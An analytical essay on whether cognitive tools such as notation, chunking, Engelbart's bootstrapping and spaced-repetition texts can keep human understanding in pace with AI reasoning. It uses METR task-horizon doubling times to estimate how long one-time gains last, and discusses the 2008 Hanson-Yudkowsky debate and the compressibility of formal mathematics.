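# Whether cognitive tools can keep human understanding in step with machine reasoning

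## What it would mean for human understanding to keep pace

A cognitive tool is anything outside the head that helps a person think, such as a shopping list, a notation, a diagram, a proof checker or a computer interface. Appleton's *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects* gives older examples, including written language, maps, and the Hindu-Arabic numerals, which let people calculate on paper where they had once needed an abacus. People have used such tools for thousands of years to get around the limits of their own memory and attention. Artificial intelligence is a harder test for these tools because AI systems reason faster and at greater length each year, and people can judge, correct or learn from that reasoning only if someone can follow it. Better tools might keep human understanding in step, or they might only raise human ability once before the machines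 pull ahead again.

### Memory, chunks and bandwidth

Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. For example, people can easily repeat a sentence of four to six words one second after hearing it, but they begin to struggle when the sentence is long and convoluted (Oberauer, 2019, *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*). According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the contents are lost in 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, and the estimated capacity has come down from about seven chunks to about four.

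A chunk is a group of items that a trained person handles as one. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* gives the analogy of people comparing two business proposals, who call them Plan A and Plan B and leave the details in the files. The paper also describes classic studies in which chess masters remembered positions from real games much better than novices did, but remembered randomly placed pieces about as badly. Training had made the masters' chunks larger without increasing the number they could hold. Much of the later argument depends on this result, because it means that working memory holds a fixed number of chunks but the amount in each chunk can grow. Someone has to learn a chunk before they can use it.

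Serial bandwidth is how much information a person can take in or act on per second, one thing after another. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains how to estimate a typist's rate from the number of characters typed per second and how unpredictable they are. Hitting a key harder adds no information because the text is the same. The paper cites a survey by Zheng and Meister for the finding that the rate tends to be on the order of 10 bits per second across very different activities.

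Cognitive tools address these limits in two ways. One is to move the load elsewhere, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Offloading items from memory* gives grocery lists, online calendars and using a calculator to work out a restaurant tip as everyday examples. Storing information in a device frees the working memory that would otherwise hold it. But according to *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, offloading weakens memory even as it improves performance.

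The other way is to change the representation, the form in which information is presented. A list of turns and a street map can describe the same route, but the map is more useful to a driver who misses a turn.

### Three kinds of gain

When people say a tool makes them ten times better at something, they may mean any of three things, and whether the gain lasts depends on which one applies.

A constant-factor gain multiplies ability by a fixed number and leaves its growth rate unchanged. Someone who learns to read twice as fast gets through twice as many reports this year as they otherwise would, and still only twice as many in ten years, however long the reports have become.

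A tool can also change how effort grows with the size of the problem. Someone looking for a name in an unordered list reads half of it on average, which is 500 names out of a thousand or 500,000 out of a million. If the list is alphabetical, they can open it in the middle, discard the wrong half and repeat, which takes about 10 looks for a thousand names and about 20 for a million. Alphabetical order therefore reduces the work by a factor of 50 for the short list and 25,000 for the long one. Sorting is still a one-time improvement, but its value rises as the list grows. If understanding worked this way, doubling the size of a machine's argument would add one step for the human reader instead of doubling the work. How much of understanding does work this way is a separate question. A milder improvement of the same kind might change effort that grows with the square of the size into effort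 that grows in proportion to it, but doubling the size would still double the work.

A compounding gain also speeds up later improvements. Learning to read is a familiar example, because a child who can read learns most other things faster, including how to read harder books. Only compounding gains give human understanding a growth rate of its own to compare with that of machines.

### The catch-up formula

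A little arithmetic shows how much a one-time gain is worth. Suppose the difficulty of what machines do doubles every *d* months, so that after *t* months it stands at 2^(*t*/*d*) times its starting level. Suppose also that a new tool multiplies what people can understand by *k*, once. The machines have used up the gain when 2^(*t*/*d*) = *k*, which gives

*t* = *d* × log₂(*k*)

where log₂(*k*) is simply the number of doublings it takes to reach *k*. Ten is about 3.3 doublings. With *d* = 4 months, a tenfold gain in human understanding therefore buys about 13 months, and a hundredfold gain only 13 months more.

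The obvious candidate for *d* comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, and at 196.5 days over the whole series. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on The Information,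 puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 12 months.

| Doubling time of AI task length | Tenfold gain lasts | Hundredfold gain lasts | Thousandfold gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 4.3 months (January 2026, models since 2023) | 14 months | 29 months | 43 months |
| 6.5 months (January 2026, whole series) | 21 months | 43 months | 64 months |

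The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly favorable for the formula, which needs only the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

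*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that a doubling of task length is not always the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

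Task length is only a stand-in. The formula uses the difficulty of comprehending what a machine has done, while METR measures how long a person would take to do it. Comprehending the work can take less time than doing it, or more. An engineer may spend a week finding a fault, then fix it with a one-line correction that a colleague understands in a minute. A machine may also reach a result by a route so unlike any human one that following it takes longer than doing the task in the ordinary way. The true *d* for comprehension may be longer or shorter than 3.6 months, and the table is a guide only to the rough scale of the answer.

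The formula extends to compounding gains. If human understanding itself doubles every *h* months, people keep pace when *h* is no larger than *d*. When *h* is larger, they still fall behind, but more slowly than they would without compounding. Suppose tools doubled human understanding every year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. If *d* is 3.6 months, the gap would still double about every five months, and an additional one-time tenfold gain would last 17 months, compared with 12 without compounding.

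### Verification, understanding and whose understanding it is

The formula concerns understanding, but many people who ask whether humans can keep up with AI have verification in mind, which is less demanding. Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, with or without knowing why, while understanding it means grasping why it holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and notice when it fails. A person can verify a finished sudoku by checking its rows, columns and boxes without getting any better at solving the next one.

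This split is sharpest in mathematics, where proofs can be written in a formal language and a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check every step. A proof can pass this check without teaching its readers anything. People complained of this after OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated proofs in autumn 2026. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that the trouble may lie partly in the representation, since a proof has many equivalent forms and some may be clearer than the one the AI found. Letovsky proposes measuring clarity by length, relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that can refer to "groups" doesn't need to spell out what a group is, whereas an AI that never introduces a useful definition will repeat the same pattern in full each time.

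This is the same economy as chunking, but on the page instead of in the head. It is probably too simple as a full account of insight (Letovsky, who is not a mathematician, allows that there may be other criteria), and a short proof helps only readers who already know the library. But the account suggests that a checked proof and an understood one can have the same content, though translating between them takes some work.

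One person's understanding also differs from a community's. *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) describes other people as among the oldest external thinking tools, since people have always handed parts of a problem to someone with a better memory or a different skill. Here, a community understands something when its members can together explain every part and how the parts fit, even if no single member could explain the whole, just as no engineer needs to understand all of an airliner.

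The limits on working memory and serial bandwidth apply to individuals, so a community can in principle go well beyond them by adding members. How far it gets depends on whether the material can be divided into parts that people can understand separately. METR similarly points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once, whereas in debugging a complex system each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A machine argument that divides into independent parts poses little difficulty for a large enough group of readers, but when each step depends on earlier ones, a single person has to understand the whole argument, at least in outline.

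### Where machine reasoning stands in December 2026

Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of other kinds of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

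Performance at work may lag well behind performance on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark projections with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, Naam's reconstruction of the benchmark trend projects a task length of 26.7 hours for September 1. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds slower growth in the internal numbers. The comparison relies on converting scores from another index into task lengths, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But if the direction is right, *d* is longer for ordinary work, and a one-time gain in understanding would last longer too.

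Other evidence points to a shorter *d*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully assess the estimate. If the doubling time of task length halved from its present 3.6 months, a tenfold gain in understanding would last six months.

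### Five positions

Five positions on the question recur, and each amounts to a different bet about the quantities above.

- Tools compound: people can use improved tools to improve the making of tools, as the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart hoped, so that human understanding acquires a growth rate of its own.
- Notation raises the ceiling: a good notation or interface relieves working memory, as Kenneth Iverson argued of shared notation, and opens up thoughts that were out of reach before.
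- The ceiling is fixed: attention, working memory and serial bandwidth do not improve, so every tool yields a one-time multiple that faster machines soon use up.
- AI can design representations for us: the systems that produce the difficult reasoning can also produce the notation, summaries and pictures that fit it to a human reader, and will get better at both together.
- Checking can replace understanding: people can safely rely on results they do not understand, provided that they have trustworthy means of verifying them.

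## The case that tools compound: Engelbart's bootstrapping

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) is the fullest statement of the hope that tools compound. In it, Engelbart proposed that engineers could redesign a person's ability to handle complex problems much as they would redesign any other system. He wrote the report at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force, when programmers did not normally work directly at a computer. It contains an argument for compounding that is still open to testing, and a plan that Engelbart went on to follow.

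### The person as a system

Engelbart starts from the same limits that lead others to expect a fixed ceiling. A person acts on the world only through limited motor channels and learns about it only through limited sensory ones, and the mind "neither learns nor acts by large leaps." People nevertheless solve problems far bigger than any single step they can take, because their culture supplies ways of breaking the problems down. Engelbart sorts these into four classes:

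- artifacts, the physical objects people use, including those for handling symbols
- language, the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them
- methodology, the procedures and strategies by which a person organizes work
- training, which brings skill with the other three to the point where they are useful

Engelbart calls the combination an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He expected the whole system to do what the person could not do unaided, without any increase in the person's native intelligence.

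Large processes in such a system consist of smaller ones. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up letters, and writing is one step in organizing a committee or changing a policy. Since many high-level activities share the same low-level ones, improving one low-level activity can improve many high-level ones. Engelbart's example is an imaginary writing machine, in effect a word processor, with a stylus that copies any line of earlier text the writer sweeps it across. The machine directly reduces retyping, but it also makes drafts easier to rearrange, so the writer can put thoughts down in any order and follow a more complex argument. Working this way gives the writer ideas for further uses of the machine.

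Engelbart and his colleagues also tested the idea in reverse by tying a pencil to a brick and comparing the results with ordinary handwriting and typing. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise, they had to write larger if they hurried, and writing a short passage twice tired the arm. Engelbart asks how civilization would have developed if this had been the best pencil available, and suggests that people would have done much less calculation and written much less careful argument. He was exploring his earlier hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads shape both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. The experiment illustrates this hypothesis well but is weak evidence for it, because showing that a very bad tool can hold people back doesn't tell us how much a tool better than the pencil would add.

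Engelbart acknowledges that the framework also has its own limit, because someone has to plan and supervise all these processes, usually the person carrying them out. He compares the arrangement to a pyramid of contractors and subcontractors in which one person does all the managing, so a more elaborate method takes attention away from the problem it was meant to solve. He expected significant gains from computers even if they only made this supervision easier.

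### Bootstrapping and the three levels of work

Engelbart envisioned a loop in which better ways of handling symbols help people form better concepts, and those concepts let them organize procedures that were previously too complicated for them. Some of those procedures are themselves better ways of handling symbols, so the loop can start again. Engelbart observes that most people who first consider computer aids for thinking picture only a "one-pass improvement."

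Bootstrapping is a plan for improving tools faster by choosing the right first users. Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to test whether a program works, but mainly because the research itself consisted largely of programming. Four to six people would build tools for their own work and use them to build the next ones. They would focus on the kind of programming their research required. Later, one group would keep making tools for toolmakers while another turned the results into systems for everyone else.

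Engelbart had earlier favored controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but by 1962 he wanted only enough method to tell when something had improved and which of two innovations was worth more. He thought real progress would be obvious, and that if nobody could see any after a year or so, the team should make its methods more scientific.

Engelbart saw no reason not to expect gains comparable to those in personal travel since horses and sailing ships. If that means going from a horse at 10 miles an hour to a jet at 500, the gain is fiftyfold. Machines whose task length doubles every 3.6 months would match a one-time gain of that size in about 20 months. To keep up after that, people would have to keep using their improved tools to build better ones.

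Thirty years later, in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, Engelbart (1992) divided an organization's activity into three levels. Level A is the work the organization exists to do, level B improves how it does A, and level C improves how it does B. In a hospital, treating patients would be A, redesigning the admissions process would be B, and teaching the redesign team to run better trials would be C.

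Engelbart describes the effects in terms of calculus. An investment in A gives a one-time boost. An investment in B raises the rate at which A improves, and an investment in C raises the rate at which that rate increases. He calls these effects "single and double compounding," which is generous. Suppose an organization's ability stands at 100:

| How ability improves | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
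|---|---|---|---|
| One gain of 10 points | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 points every year | 200 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on | 650 | 12,850 | 50,600 |
| 10% of current ability every year | 259 | 11,739 | 1,378,061 |

Only the last row compounds in the ordinary sense, although the rising additions stay ahead of it for about half a century. Compounding requires each gain in ability to enlarge the next. Engelbart provides for this with a feedback path through which the people doing B and C work use their own products. He says this is where the word "bootstrapping" became a fixed part of his thinking.

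### What the laboratory built

*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes the result of the plan at the Stanford Research Institute. One shared computer served 12 workstations, most of them in the researchers' own offices. Each workstation had a display, a keyboard, a five-key handset for entering commands with one hand, and a pointing device called the mouse, which had outperformed the light pen and the joystick in the team's tests. Users needed about five hours of practice before the handset became worthwhile.

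The software, called NLS, stored every document as an outline of numbered statements. A reader could display only the top levels, only the first line of each statement, or only statements with particular content. Skilled users changed these settings several times within a few seconds. The team wrote its plans, programs and reports in this format. New readers tended to dislike the format at first and later prefer it to ordinary text.

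The clearest case of tools making tools was how the team changed the system's commands. At first they drew the commands on charts and then programmed them separately. Later they created a language for describing commands and a translator that turned a description directly into a working system. The same description seemed likely to serve as an accurate user's manual. They built the translator with Tree Meta, another of their programs, which made translators. The team could then make many changes by editing a description instead of doing new programming.

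In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby recalls that he went to a live demonstration of the system in San Francisco without knowing what to expect, was astonished by it, and later joined the laboratory's staff. It is harder to say how much the tools sped up the making of further tools. Engelbart (1970), in *Advanced Intellect-Augmentation Techniques*, a report to NASA, calls the developers' move to working on-line an encouraging success. By then the staff used NLS heavily every day and had begun to gather around a single console to work on shared files, which led the laboratory to shift its aim from helping individuals to helping teams. But the report relies on the staff's subjective descriptions of working this way. These make a good case that the tools were useful, but they can't show whether the second round of improvements was as large as the first.

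### The argument of 2008

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated online in late 2008 whether an AI able to improve itself would do so very quickly. Hanson imagined a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools again, and continues until it can more or less take over the world. He thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying this, although Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world. Engelbart had seen early on that computer tools were unusually useful for improving one another, had understood in some detail what they would look like, and had led a skilled team for years. Hanson implied that if a group with those advantages did not get far ahead of everyone else, people should be slower to expect a small AI project to do so.

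Yudkowsky replied that the tools reached too little of the work. A text editor helps with moving sentences around, but the writer still has to think of them. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the labor of writing went into fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. The general formula is

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

where *f* is the share of the work that the tool affects and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If handling text takes a fifth of a toolmaker's effort, even an infinitely fast editor raises output by only 25%. If it takes a fiftieth, the most it can add is about 2%.

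This argument is strong if people keep doing the same mix of work, but Engelbart denied that they would. His writing machine was meant to make new ways of thinking practical as well as speed up old ones. The main disagreement is over whether that happened to any great extent, and a formula for time saved cannot settle it.

Yudkowsky's other point was that a team as small as one laboratory gets most of the technology it uses from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up that progress overall by only half a percent.

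In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares a single improvement to a man earning $100,000 a year who buys a bond paying $500 a year and spends the interest. The bond raises his income, but his wealth still grows in a straight line. It would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting the interest. On this view, Engelbart's tools helped people build better tools, but too little to produce many further improvements.

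The comparison suggests giving the man $10,000 from nowhere and testing whether his income then grows faster. Yudkowsky applied the same test to the chipmaker Intel, imagining that its engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 without any of the knowledge that went into them. He guessed that the doubling time for computing power would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. A commenter objected that modern chips were too complex to design or simulate on 1998 machines. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many of the old machines together and spend somewhat more, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He acknowledged that he did not work at Intel, and neither side produced figures from anyone who did.

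Others thought Engelbart had in effect succeeded, but not by himself. One commenter pointed out that nobody could lay out two billion transistors on a chip without using existing chips. Another said most of the inventions came from outside Engelbart's laboratory because there were far more people outside it. This is a fair reply to Hanson's example, since a feedback loop too weak to sustain growth in one laboratory might still sustain it in a whole industry that makes nearly all of its own tools. But an industry also adds money, factories and people every year, so tools don't account for all of its growth. The commenter who credited outside inventors also acknowledged this, saying that each generation of computing makes the next easier to develop but does not develop it on its own.

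Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's numbers too, asking whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was the part of the gain that went into making better tools. Most office work doesn't help make better tools, however much faster it gets. Hanson also objected that factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, so the question becomes how much each turn of the loop adds. Yudkowsky's later report on self-improving AI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accordingly treats the returns on reinvested thinking as the key issue.

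### When improvements add up without limit

Suppose each round of tools makes toolmakers 10% better at their work, and that this includes making the next round. After fifty rounds they are 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as able as when they started. Now suppose the first round gives 10% but each later round gives half as much as the one before:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

After five rounds the total gain is about 20.6%, and more rounds never bring it above about 21%. Someone who saw only the first round could not tell which of the two cases they were in.

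The toolmakers' ability can grow without limit even if the gains shrink from round to round. If *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and so on are the gains in successive rounds, written as fractions, then the toolmakers' ability relative to where they started is the product (1 + *g*₁)(1 + *g*₂)(1 + *g*₃)…. This product is unbounded whenever the sum *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … is unbounded. For example, ability grows without limit if the gain in each round is 10% divided by the round number, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. But doubling the toolmakers' ability would then take about 620 rounds, so unlimited growth is not enough if it is this slow.

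The length of a round matters as much as the gain it brings. At a steady 10% per round, ability doubles in a little over seven rounds, so matching a machine doubling time of 3.6 months would take a new round every two weeks. Engelbart and English say that their user system evolved over five years and three earlier computers. If each computer counts as a round, a round took about 15 months, and gains of 10% would have doubled ability about every nine years. To match today's machines, each 15-month round would have had to make people about 18 times more able. This estimate is rough because the team also made many smaller changes between computers.

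### Which series the record resembles

Computer hardware looks like the first series. In the version of Moore's Law used in the 2008 debate, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, which is growth by a constant percentage. The curve alone doesn't show that better computers caused the growth, because a steadily rising budget could produce a similar curve.

*The Curve of Capability*, an essay on the pace of technical progress, offers a way to reconcile the two sides of the Intel argument. Designers use each generation of computers to design the next, but each new generation takes twice as much computing power to design in the same time. If the new machines are twice as powerful, the designers finish no sooner than before. They would fall behind without the better tools, as the commenter said, but the tools do not speed up progress, which is close to what Yudkowsky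 said. The loop may be real and still only cancel out the growing difficulty. A later section covers how fast research has become harder and how many more researchers it now takes.

The record for tools that help people think looks more like the second series. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, a historical article, traces hypertext, on-screen editing, e-mail, video conferencing, graphical interfaces and the World Wide Web back to the laboratory's work. These inventions gave billions of people good tools, which probably helped communities more than it helped any one reader. But someone studying a difficult document today still points with a mouse, follows links and opens or closes parts of an outline, as Engelbart's staff did in 1968. Search and the amount of material online are large additions, though it isn't clear that they help people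 understand a hard argument much faster once they have found it. Later designers of tools for thought believe that much better interfaces remain to be invented. If they are right, the gains may have shrunk because few people were trying.

This is a judgment from the general pattern, and nobody in the 2008 exchange had measurements to replace it. Testing it would mean giving similar toolmakers the same job, some with this round's tools and some with the last round's, and repeating the comparison over several rounds. Engelbart's choice of programmers would have made that comparison fairly easy to set up. Testers would also have to score how well the toolmakers understood the result, as well as how quickly they produced it.

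AI could make each round of bootstrapping much shorter, since a system that writes software in hours can build new interfaces faster than any team could in 1968. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace might reflect a loop of Engelbart's kind, if AI help with research is the cause. But that loop improves the models, and human understanding would also compound only if learning each new tool made people better at designing the next one. Engelbart's own list includes training, which still takes human time.

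## The case that notation and interfaces raise the ceiling

A tool can become more valuable over time without helping anyone build another tool, if it saves more effort on large problems than on small ones, as alphabetical order does. People who think notation raises the ceiling believe the best representations do this too. They also make the stronger claim that a good representation lets people think things they could not have thought without it.

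### Tally marks and digits

The simplest way to write a number is to draw one tally mark for each thing counted. A million takes a million marks this way, but only seven digits in decimal notation.

| Number | Tally marks | Digits | Tally marks per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1,000 | 4 | 250 |
| A million | 1,000,000 | 7 | about 143,000 |
| A billion | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 100 million |

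Making a number ten times larger requires ten times as many tally marks but only one more digit, so the advantage of writing it in digits grows with the number.

In principle, digits only save time over tallies, but they save enough to make possible calculations that nobody could otherwise finish. To multiply two seven-digit numbers with tallies, a person could draw at least a million rows of at least a million marks, which would take more than 31,000 years at one mark per second. With digits, it takes 49 one-digit multiplications and some adding.

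Working memory provides a better argument for the stronger claim. Some thoughts require a person to compare several things at once. Someone who has to compare twelve unfamiliar items in their head can't succeed by going more slowly, because they will forget the first items before they reach the last. They can do it if they know the twelve as three familiar groups.

### What good notation does

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argues that good notation frees the brain for harder problems by relieving it of routine work. His main example is the decimal numerals. He also invites doubters to write out *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* in words, which produces a long sentence that takes some effort to follow, whereas a reader can grasp the symbols almost by eye. Whitehead compares deliberate thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can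 make only a few times and should save for decisive moments.

Division shows how much notation can extend what people can do. According to *An introduction to mathematics*, dividing whole numbers once required the highest mathematical ability, and a Greek mathematician would have thought it impossible for the whole population of Western Europe to learn it. Schools also helped, since people had to learn the modern numerals before they could use them, but schools could hardly have taught everyone the older methods.

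Whitehead wanted to increase the number of things people can do without thinking, which is different from increasing what they understand. Many people can do long division but cannot explain why it works. Notation may therefore extend what people can do more than what they can explain or correct.

Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, was more interested in how notation leads people to new ideas. In *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (1979), he says a good notation should make it easy to express whatever comes up in a problem, suggest results in other problems, keep detail out of the way, need few symbols, and lend itself to formal proof. He also wanted computers to be able to run it.

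Iverson's example of suggestiveness comes from APL, where the expressions for adding up a row of equal numbers and for multiplying them together differ by one symbol. Adding five twos gives 2 × 5, and multiplying five twos gives 2⁵. Because the expressions are so similar, someone who knows a fact about multiplication has a reason to look for a matching fact about powers. In another of his examples, the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 is drawn as a triangle of dots. A second triangle turned upside down completes a five-by-six rectangle, so the sum is half of 30. The same picture shows why the first million whole numbers add up to half of 1,000,000 × 1,000,001, and it replaces nearly a million additions.

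Iverson also recognized that a notation is more useful if it covers more topics, but less useful if its users have to remember more vocabulary and grammar. So he built the sum of the first *N* numbers out of two more general operations instead of giving it its own symbol.

### Compression in the head

In *Mathematical Education*, the mathematician Thurston (1990) writes that people may struggle with a mathematical idea for a long time, but once they understand it well, they can recall it whole and use it as one step in thinking about something else. He remembered discovering in fifth grade that the answer to 134 divided by 29 is simply 134/29. Until then, "134 divided by 29" had meant a tedious chore, but the fraction was a finished object he could use immediately. He ran to tell his father, who saw only two ways of writing the same thing.

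In the terms used so far, Thurston had acquired a chunk. He also points out that mathematics is a tall subject, in which each layer has to wait for the ones below it. Many calculus students, for example, add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. Experts easily forget how much they once had to learn. One of Thurston's students, asked to help a child subtract fractions, was startled by how many steps there were.

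*The human brain and mathematics* (2021) favors the view that people compress mathematics in their heads by forming new mental units, rather than by removing redundancy as a computer does when it shrinks a file. An editor can shorten a proof for a reader, but the reader still has to form the units. *Questions, Explanation and Synthesis in Service Mathematics* (2026) draws on the work of the mathematician Alexandre Borovik to argue that a compact object can carry a great deal of earlier work if people have a way to get back to that work. Someone who can use the object but can't get back to the work behind it will have trouble noticing when it no longer applies.

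### Ten layers and a million items

Suppose a person can handle four things at a time, which is roughly the current estimate. If one symbol stands for four items, a symbol on the next layer stands for four of those symbols, and so on, then a symbol on layer *n* covers 4ⁿ items. A symbol on the tenth layer covers 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 items. The person never has to deal with more than four things at once, and can get from the top symbol to any single item by opening ten symbols in turn. A company in which every manager has four direct reports works the same way.

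This would make keeping up with machines much easier. If the length of a machine's arguments doubled every 3.6 months, like the length of the tasks AI can do, readers would need one more layer for each fourfold increase, or about one every seven months.

The catch is that someone has to learn what the symbols mean, and the number of definitions depends on how much of the structure repeats:

| Structure of the million items | Definitions needed |
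|---|---|
| Every group on a layer is the same | 10 |
| Each layer has at most 100 different groups | 685 |
| No group ever repeats | 349,525 |

In the best case, the first layer is one group of four repeated 262,144 times, so it needs only one definition, as does each layer above it. Tally marks fit this case because they are all alike, so the tally example is about as favorable as possible. In the worst case, every group is different, so the first layer needs 262,144 definitions, the second needs 65,536, and so on up to the single symbol at the top. The layers would still help a reader find their way around, like a table of contents, but they wouldn't reduce the amount to learn.

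### How much of mathematics repeats

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this dependence on structure. It compares two simple models of mathematics. In one, all that matters is how many of each piece there are, as in a shopping basket. If the named pieces are 1, 10, 100 and so on, a person can make any number below a million by adding at most 54 pieces, and any number below ten million by adding at most 63. A few well-chosen names therefore extend a person's reach exponentially.

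In the other model, order matters and the sequences follow no rules, so even a large supply of names extends a person's reach only by a fixed multiple. For example, there are so many possible strings of random letters that a dictionary of a million abbreviations can't shorten a typical one by much more than a factor of four. With a trillion abbreviations, the limit is only about eight. Whether definitions produce a constant-factor gain or one that grows with the problem therefore depends on the material.

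Aksenov and colleagues tested which model fits real mathematics by examining MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems written for the proof assistant Lean. They measured the length of each item as written, then its expanded length after replacing every defined term with its definition until only basic symbols remained. The written length was about the same however many layers of definitions lay underneath, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest item expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. These results fit the favorable model, because mathematicians who know the layer below can read that item as written, though nobody could read its expanded form.

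This is strong evidence that notation has already raised the ceiling in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about what machines will produce, because MathLib contains the mathematics that people could follow and found worth writing down. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is a vanishingly small part of all valid deductions, and that its compressibility sets it apart. Other subjects may be harder to compress than mathematics. A tax code, for example, contains many exceptions that no general definition covers.

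*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives a reason to expect that machines, like people, will keep to mathematics that can be compressed. Even an AI a billion times faster than people could not work through a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so it would also need good definitions. This is surely right for proofs that long, but the same AI could work through a proof with no useful structure that was a billion times longer than any person could manage. Proofs of that intermediate length would be the difficult ones for human readers.

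### New media, and the comparison with writing

Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) extend the argument from notation to computers. They say the more ambitious goal is a new medium, a set of objects and actions that lets people have thoughts that were previously impossible for them. They are disappointed that computers have so far changed thinking much less than language and writing did. Engelbart seems to have agreed. When someone asked him in 2006 how much of his vision had been achieved, he joked that it was about 2.8 percent.

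Bernstein, who has also worked on tools for thought for years, replies that this is the wrong standard, because a tool as transformative as language would carry people past the singularity, the point where change becomes too fast and deep for anyone to foresee the result. He suggests aiming instead for something as useful as bookkeeping or library shelving.

This is sensible advice for a designer, but keeping pace with machines is a demanding goal whether or not designers aim for it. Bernstein's examples may also be less modest than they sound. When a well-shelved library grows tenfold, a reader needs only a few more steps to find a book. Shelving therefore belongs with digits and alphabetical order, although it helps people find books, not understand them.

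### What Quantum Country showed

Matuschak and Nielsen's own experiment addresses the effort of learning definitions. They noticed that many quantum computing ideas are fairly simple individually, but newcomers meet so many new terms and symbols that every sentence becomes a struggle. Their online introduction, Quantum Country, therefore includes questions in the text, with 112 in the first chapter. Readers answer them while reading and again in later review sessions, and the interval before the next review grows each time they remember the answer.

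Matuschak (2024) reports in *How Might We Learn?* that the first chapter takes about four hours to read. After about an hour and a half of practice in total, the median reader could go more than two months without practicing and still answer at least 90% of the questions.

Matuschak and Nielsen withheld nine of the questions from some readers and tested them a month later to see what people would forget without practice. Most of these readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30% missed the middle three, and about 15% missed the easiest three. Readers who had practiced the questions while reading, and the next day retried any they had missed, did better. A third group also reviewed all nine questions after a week, which took less than a minute. At least 90% of that group answered each question correctly.

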